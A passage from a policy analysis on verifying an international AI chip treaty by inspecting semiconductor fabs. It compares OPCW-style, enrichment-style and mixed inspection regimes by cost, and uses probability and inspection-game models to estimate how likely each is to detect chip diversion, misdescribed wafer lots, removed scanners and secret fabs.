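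Inspection depth would affect the budget much more if the inspectorate visited every fab each year. Moving from OCPF to Schedule 2 depth would then add 2,900 inspector-days, more than the OPCW uses for its entire industry programme.

### Spending more on the fabs that matter

None of the plans in the table distinguishes between an EUV fab and one with 30-year-old tools. A treaty could use a different rate for each class:

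| Class of fab | Plan | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 EUV fabs | One visit a year at Schedule 2 depth | 540 |
| 120 immersion DUV fabs | Schedule 2 frequency and depth | 396 |
| 150 older fabs | OCPF frequency and depth | 39 |
| Total | | 975 |

This takes about the same effort as treating all 300 fabs like Schedule 2 sites, but inspectors would see every EUV fab each year instead of about one in five. If they visited the EUV fabs every three months, roughly as long as a wafer spends on the line, the total would rise to about 2,600 inspector-days, close to what a shallow yearly visit to every fab would take. Inspecting only the 30 EUV fabs, but in the way enrichment plants are inspected, would take 3,480 inspector-days and cost about €33 million.

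The example's original 30 visits a year would take 250 inspector-days at OCPF depth or 540 at Schedule 2 depth. Twenty inspectors could easily handle either, so a treaty that started with this budget could use the deeper visits. Its fixed costs would probably be a bigger burden than its travel costs.

The burden on the fabs would rise faster than these totals suggest, because it would fall on a few companies. Under the enrichment-style plan, an EUV fab would have inspectors on site for 43 days a year (ten for the full check and 33 for the monthly visits). A company with five such fabs in one country would host a team on most working days. Remote monitoring could reduce this. If scanner logs reached the inspectorate automatically and inspectors came every three months, each fab would have inspectors on site for 19 days a year instead of 43, and would need 68 inspector-days instead of 116.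 In exchange, the fab would have to accept a permanent data link, and some chipmakers might prefer more frequent visits.

### Keeping the inspectors and the money

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap overstates the difficulty of recruiting fab inspectors, who would need to know lithography and production records rather than how to train an AI system. But experienced lithography engineers are scarce, and chipmakers would compete for them.

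The OPCW makes this problem worse by limiting most staff to about seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. With the same rule, an inspectorate of 71 people would have to replace about ten every year. In the chip industry, the rule would also create a security risk. A departing inspector would know the layout, capacity and success rates of many competing fabs, and the obvious next employer would be a company that owns one of them. It would be safer to offer longer careers and ban inspectors from working for a chipmaker for some years afterwards, though the inspectorate would have to pay people enough to accept the ban.

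The OPCW's crisis in 2026 is a warning for a treaty with only 12 members, where one state might easily owe a quarter of the dues. If that state also had the most advanced fabs, it could stop inspections just by paying late, without refusing entry to anyone.

As a precaution, the treaty could require a reserve large enough to pay for a full year of visits, kept separate from money for salaries and buildings. It could also charge a fee for each declared fab or scanner, payable before the year begins. Spread evenly, the €24 million plan would cost about €80,000 per fab, which is trivial for a company that owns EUV scanners, but the owner of a small, old factory might object. A fee based on scanners would be fairer and would give the inspectorate a reason to count them carefully. It would also give companies a reason to declare fewer than they have, so the bills would need to be based on the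 toolmakers' delivery records.

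## Calculating what each regime would catch

In the invented example, monitoring the 30 EUV fabs closely would cost tens of millions of euros a year more than visiting them occasionally. To judge whether close monitoring is worth the extra money, the treaty's members need to know how much more likely inspectors would be to catch a violation. A simple formula gives a first estimate from the visit probability and the visit sensitivity.

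### One site that keeps cheating

Suppose a declared site breaks the treaty and goes on doing so. Let p be the chance that inspectors visit it in a given year, and q the chance that a visit exposes the violation. Inspectors catch the site that year only if they both visit and notice, so the chance of detection is pq and the chance of escape is 1 − pq. A site that is still undetected after t years must have escaped in every one of them. The chance of detection within t years is therefore:

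1 − (1 − pq)^t

In 2024 the OPCW inspected 137 of 4,441 OCPFs and 42 of 229 Schedule 2 sites, so p is 3.1 per cent for OCPFs and 18.3 per cent for Schedule 2 sites. Nobody has measured q, so the table shows results for three assumed values.

| Class of site | Visit sensitivity (q) | Detected within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Years until an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
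| OCPF | 100% | 3.1% | 14.5% | 27% | 22 |
| OCPF | 50% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 14% | 45 |
| OCPF | 10% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% | 224 |
| Schedule 2 | 100% | 18.3% | 64% | 87% | 3.4 |
| Schedule 2 | 50% | 9.2% | 38% | 62% | 7.2 |
| Schedule 2 | 10% | 1.8% | 9% | 17% | 37 |

The IAEA defines a "low" detection probability as 20 per cent. If every visit succeeded, inspectors would reach that level in about one year at a Schedule 2 site and seven years at an OCPF.

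An inspection can fail even when inspectors go to the right building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers replaced servers that had already been shipped, so an inspector who read only the stickers would have found nothing missing. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

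Auditors use the same formula. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks eight of a company's 20 data protection controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of finding a given fault is 32 per cent in one audit and 69 per cent over three. The book concludes that regulators gain more from more accurate or better-targeted checks than from extra auditors.

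Whether inspectors should make longer visits to fabs or more of them depends on the violation. A four-day visit takes about 2.2 times as many inspector-days as a one-day visit. It raises the chance of finding four misdescribed lots of wafers from 1.7 to 6.5 per cent, so longer visits are a better use of inspectors' time for that violation. But it raises the chance of noticing a missing scanner only from 95 to 99 per cent, so an inspectorate that cares mainly about scanners should make more short visits.

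### Several cheating sites

If a state cheats at k sites and exposing any one of them would reveal the programme, the exponent becomes kt. With q at 50 per cent, the chance of catching a programme at OCPFs within five years rises from 7.5 per cent with one site to 21 per cent with three and 54 per cent with ten.

This slightly understates the chance, because inspectors rarely draw the same site twice in a year. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which considers how to search satellites for hidden warheads, compares such inspections to drawing from an urn without replacement. The correction is small when the list of sites is long. If five of 300 fabs are cheating and inspectors make 30 random visits, the chance of visiting at least one cheating fab is 41.2 per cent instead of 41.0.

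Spreading a programme over many sites is therefore risky, so a state will prefer to use a single site if it can, and it will choose one where pq is low.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every site in a class has the same chance of a visit. The OPCW's selection pools are designed to make those chances unequal, and about 70 per cent of OCPF inspections come from pool A, according to the OPCW. Suppose half of all OCPFs had a 5.2 per cent yearly chance of a visit and the other half 1 per cent. The average would still be 3.1 per cent, and perfect visits would catch a randomly placed violator within five years 14.2 per cent of the time, almost the same as before. But a violator who knew which sites were in which half could choose a less-visited site and face only a 4.9 per cent chance of being caught, so the average is a fair guide only to accidental violations.

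The calculation also treats each year's draw as independent of the last, but an OCPF moves to pool D after its first inspection and its relevance score falls. If inspectors did not return within the five years, the five-year figure for a q of 50 per cent would be 7.3 per cent instead of 7.5. The difference is small because second visits are rare. At the Schedule 2 visit rate, ruling out return visits would reduce the five-year figure from 38 to 32 per cent.

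The assumption of constant sensitivity matters more. A q of 50 per cent could mean that every visit to a violator has an even chance of success, or that half of violators are so careless that any visit would catch them while the other half hide things so well that no visit would. In the second case, the five-year figure for a Schedule 2 site is again 32 per cent, and it can never exceed 50 per cent, however many times inspectors return. Repeating the same inspection does little good against a state that has prepared for it, so varying what inspectors do may help more.

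### When a small chance of detection deters

A 7.5 per cent chance of being caught may be enough to deter a company from cheating. Inspection games are mathematical models of this problem, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules and plans around the inspections. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious studies of these games in the early 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal result as an inspection scheme that induces legal behaviour.

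*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger can either pay the fare or travel without a ticket and risk a fine. The two choices cost the same on average when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, for example, inspectors need to check one passenger in 20. Munich's figures roughly fitted this rule, and in the model the fines would also have covered the cost of the inspectors. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of that cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognise inspectors before a check begins. The operator of a chemical plant or a fab gains a similar advantage from advance notice of an inspection.

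The model for arms control is similar. Give compliance a value of zero, and let a state gain G if it cheats undetected and lose L if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is P, cheating is worth (1 − P)G − PL on average. The state does better to comply when:

P > G ÷ (G + L)

The lower the chance of detection over five years, the harsher the consequences must be to deter a violation. At 14.5 per cent, the loss from being caught must be about six times the gain from success, and at 7.5 per cent it must be 12 times the gain. At 64 per cent, a loss a little over half the gain is enough.

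A pesticide company has little to gain from nerve agents and much to lose, so it probably meets even the strictest of these conditions. A government has less to fear, as Syria did when it kept its OPCW vote until 2021, seven years after inspectors began reporting gaps in its declaration. If other states respond to only half of detected violations, the required chance of detection doubles.

Chips may be harder still, because a state might expect a forbidden AI system to protect it from the consequences of being caught. If L were only a ninth of G, inspectors would need a 90 per cent chance of detection, which is the IAEA's "high" level. Violations by companies and governments therefore call for different standards, even at the same fab.

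False alarms complicate the model because they harm both sides. An inspectorate that expects a state to comply would therefore rather not inspect it, and a state that foresees this has a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspectorate can solve this problem by announcing how strict its tests will be, if states believe the announcement. The OPCW's published selection method and yearly inspection targets are a commitment of this kind. Its funding crisis weakens that commitment, because a state considering a violation can now hope that the money for inspections will run out.

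Officials and political scientists have often objected that such models assume bad faith from states that have ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that to show that compliance is a state's best choice, analysts must work out what would happen if it cheated. Assuming bad faith is therefore a way to test the inspection scheme and does not imply that any state intends to cheat.

Detection also has to come in time. In another of Avenhaus's models, the violator's gain grows until a thorough inspection at the end of the year, which always finds the violation. If the penalty exceeds a full year's gain, the state complies even without earlier inspections. This model roughly fits a missing scanner, but not a false batch of wafers, which will have left the fab by then. *Timely inspection and deterrence* covers cases in which detection after a "critical time" no longer meets the treaty's aims. For these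 cases, t in the formula should be the critical time. If that is three months, an OCPF's 3.1 per cent annual chance of a visit falls to 0.8 per cent.

### Three regimes for 300 fabs

The invented treaty's members could choose among three regimes:

- **OPCW-style:** every fab has the same 18.3 per cent yearly chance of a four-day visit, as at Schedule 2 sites. This is the OPCW's more demanding kind of commercial inspection, and costs about €9 million a year.
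- **Enrichment-style:** inspectors visit every fab monthly and make one full check a year. Every chip has a number, and the fab keeps its scrap until inspectors have sampled it. This costs about €330 million.
- **Mixture:** the 30 EUV fabs get the enrichment-style treatment, the 120 immersion DUV fabs get the Schedule 2 rate, and the 150 older fabs get one-day visits at the OCPF rate. This takes about 3,900 inspector-days and costs about €37 million.

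The table gives the chance of detecting each violation before its deadline. It uses the sensitivities estimated earlier for fab visits and an assumed 2,400 lots in progress at every fab. An enrichment-style inspector traces lots at the same pace as the others, about 290 a year at each fab.

| Violation | Deadline | OPCW-style | Enrichment-style | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 3,200 good chips reported as scrap | 3 months | Close to zero | 90% | 90% at an EUV fab, close to zero at an immersion DUV fab |
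| (b) Four lots misdescribed | 3 months | 0.3% | 11% | 11% at an EUV fab, 0.3% at an immersion DUV fab |
| (b) A tenth of all lots misdescribed | 3 months | 4.5% | 99% | 99% at an EUV fab, 4.5% at an immersion DUV fab |
| (c) A declared scanner removed | 6 months | 9% | Over 99% | Over 99% at an EUV fab, 9% at an immersion DUV fab |
| (c) An undeclared scanner hidden in an older fab | 6 months | 9% | Over 99% | 1% |
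| (d) An undeclared fab | Before its first chips | No chance from routine visits | No chance from routine visits | No chance from routine visits |

At the OCPF rate of nine one-day visits a year, the chance of noticing a missing scanner in time would fall from 9 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The chance of finding the four false lots would be about 0.01 per cent.

A fab could under-report its output by recording good chips as scrap and diverting them. The fab in the example scraps about 400,000 chips a month. If it diverts another 3,200 this way, about one in 126 of the chips reported as scrap will be missing. Inspectors who pick 289 of the reported chips at random, by number, have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one that the fab cannot show them. The 90 per cent figure therefore depends on the chips being numbered.

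Inspectors may not need to visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking chip buyers at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, and rate the idea as highly effective. Scrap would be easy to give up because nobody wants to use it. An OPCW-style inspectorate could then reach 90 per cent detection by post, unless the violator had made thousands of convincing dummy chips with forged numbers. Chipmakers might object that their faulty chips reveal how well their processes work.

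**Misdescription.** Even with monthly visits, inspectors would trace about 73 of the 2,400 lots, on average, in the three months that the batch is on the line, and would miss all four false lots almost nine times in ten. To have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one false lot, they would need to trace 1,050. Only an automatic instrument that compares every wafer with its declared design could realistically check that many.

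The result also depends on the limit states set on training runs. The figure of four false lots assumes a limit of 10^25 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that published proposals set strict limits between 10^24 and 10^27. At the lowest limit, a violator training for 90 days would need 320 chips, which fit on eight wafers in a single lot, and monthly visits would find that lot about 3 per cent of the time. At the highest, the violator would need 8,000 wafers, and monthly visits would almost certainly find some of them.

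**Scanner removal.** More frequent visits make the greatest difference here, because nearly every visit would detect a missing scanner. If the inspectorate instead spent the mixture's €37 million on random four-day visits across all 300 fabs, it could make about 217 visits a year and would have a 36 per cent chance of noticing a missing scanner within six months, whichever fab it came from. Under the mixture, the chance is over 99 per cent at an EUV fab and 9 per cent at an immersion DUV fab.

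Which is better depends on how much more a violator would gain from an EUV scanner than from an immersion scanner. Avenhaus reports that inspectors should put more effort where cheating is more profitable, and that violators will concentrate there too. Suppose a state would lose as much by being caught as it would gain from a stolen EUV scanner. A 9 per cent chance of detection then deters it from taking an immersion scanner only if that scanner is worth no more than about a tenth as much as the EUV scanner. But either scanner could expose the violator's 80 wafers within three days, so for a single small batch the two are much closer in value than the mixture's inspection rates imply.

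### Sites with a visit probability of zero

If a fab is not on the inspectors' list, p is zero, and so is the formula's result.

The possibility of secret fabs limits what any regime for declared fabs can achieve. Suppose inspectors would catch a violation at a declared fab 99 per cent of the time, and other methods would find a secret fab 40 per cent of the time. A state able to build a secret fab faces a 40 per cent chance of detection, because it will choose the safer way to cheat. Stricter inspections of declared fabs would not raise that chance, but any improvement in the search for secret fabs would. Strict inspections still help because they force a state that wants to cheat to pay for a secret fab, which many states could not afford.

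Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden capacity. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as forbidden training runs come to need less computing. They are less worried about covert fabs for now because they consider it infeasible to build one that could make frontier AI chips. If that became feasible, such a fab would still be easier to find than the data centre using its chips.

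Satellites can reliably detect data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, unless someone has hidden them, but often miss smaller ones. The 3,200 chips in the running example would be equivalent to a few thousand H100s at most, so the fab may be the last place where inspectors have a good chance of finding them.

Existing chips are a more immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They estimate that investigators could probably trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is about 300 times the 3,200 chips in the example. A state with access to some of them would not need to cheat at a fab. A treaty that began with fab inspections and left existing chips uncounted would therefore miss this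 source of chips.

### What researchers have proposed

Andersson Sundén and colleagues' 2026 proposal is the closest to an OPCW for AI. They do not want to give the job to the IAEA. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that resembles the OPCW as an institution, especially in how it involves industry, but gathers its evidence more like the body set up to verify the ban on nuclear tests. That body, the CTBTO, has a network of 337 monitoring facilities that run continuously. The proposal has three parts:

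- **A global monitoring network** would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with data that operators volunteer.
- **On-site inspections** would follow up anomalies and requests from member states. Inspectors would also make routine visits to the most important facilities.
- **Automatic challenges** would begin when the data showed a sufficiently suspicious pattern of computing, so that no government had to accuse another.

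They also want states to promise not to obstruct one another's satellites and other national means of surveillance. All ten such promises in their database of 33 treaties are in bilateral agreements, so including one in a multilateral agreement would be new. They expect continual revisions to inspection procedures because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

The proposal covers AI as a whole and gives little detail on fabs. But suppose software checked every fab's records monthly, flagging 1 per cent of honest fabs by mistake and 30 per cent of fabs with a missing scanner. The 300 fabs would produce 36 false alarms a year. Following up all of them with four-day visits would cost about €6 million, less than the OPCW-style regime. Inspectors would have an 87 per cent chance of finding a missing scanner within six months, compared with 9 per cent from random visits.

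Choosing inspections by anomalies works only if the violation shows up in the data. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, but 80 wafers do not noticeably change a fab's electricity use or exports. If the software flagged the fab with four false lots no more often than an honest one, inspectors would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of finding the lots in time. That is slightly worse than with random visits, so an inspectorate that relied on anomalies would still need some random visits.

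Other proposals involve monitoring fabs more directly. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found that six include tracking chip production, but only three include fab inspections, including those by Scher and Thiergart and by Wasil and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart would use inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check a fab's capacity and look for unauthorised production. They rate this as highly feasible within a year, given enough political will, partly because fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. Wasil and colleagues would allow permanent inspectors at fabs, and warn that a manufacturer might conceal part of its capacity.

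The strictest plan is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Monitors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a declared data centre. They would also monitor factories that make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. A fab that the monitors could not track would have to stop making AI chips until they could, and the treaty's council could limit total production. The paper argues that this is practical because most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support.

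The rule on untracked fabs would change incentives as well as detection. Under the OPCW's system, a site that makes inspection difficult may end up with an "uncertainty" in a report. Under the draft treaty, a chipmaker that obstructed monitoring would lose income every day. But the draft's council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the monitoring body's decisions. The draft also leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written.

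*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a broader list of options, including inspecting fabs to confirm that they make only authorised designs or stay within a production limit. It also suggests using satellite images and electricity readings to verify that selected fabs have shut down. A shutdown is much easier to verify than a limit, because a closed fab has no legitimate production that could hide forbidden chips.

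Some researchers would put the main effort into data centres. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes making AI chips keep records that inspectors could sample. Inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year, out of an assumed 10 million worldwide, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its completion. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors. The estimate assumes much faster chips than those of 2023, and the method needs security features that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes as immature. Ansari expects the most important hardware mechanisms to take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. Physical inspection is available now, but it is labour-intensive and not continuous.

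Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks in a data centre, where they would check that nobody had tampered with the remote monitoring. Fab inspectors could similarly check a random sample of the instruments that read scanner logs and compare wafers. They would then need to see much less of the chipmaker's process, and a state would have to disable many instruments to hide a large violation. Inspectors would be less likely to catch a small violation, which a state might be able to hide by disabling one instrument.

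### The case for each regime

The OPCW-style regime is cheap, treats every fab alike and leaves no declared fab entirely safe for a violator. It is also more likely to detect violations that last longer. A scanner that stays missing for five years has a 63 per cent chance of being detected, and the toolmaker's records might reveal it sooner. This could be enough if the treaty's main purpose were to stop states from slowly building up illegal production. It would not be enough to stop a single forbidden training run, because a state could finish one five months after the wafers left the fab, most likely before inspectors had visited.

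The enrichment-style regime would detect most violations at declared fabs with a probability of 90 per cent or more, including those by governments that have little fear of punishment. But half of the €330 million a year would go to inspecting the 150 older fabs, where a violator would first need to install a better scanner. Monthly visits would still usually miss the four false lots. Automatic comparison of wafers could find them, and inspectors could visit less often once the instruments were in place.

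The mixture provides the same assurance at EUV fabs for about a ninth of the cost. It is weaker at the other 270 fabs, especially those with immersion scanners, where a violator would face no more scrutiny than under the OPCW-style regime. To reduce this weakness, the inspectorate could monitor an immersion DUV fab as closely as the EUV fabs if it uses repeated exposures to print patterns fine enough for restricted chips. If 20 of the 120 immersion fabs did so, the yearly cost would rise to about €58 million. Inspectors would identify these fabs from the number of exposures per layer that each fab declares. A fab that understated this number would keep its 18.3 per cent yearly chance of a visit, so visiting inspectors would need to compare the declared number with the scanners' logs.
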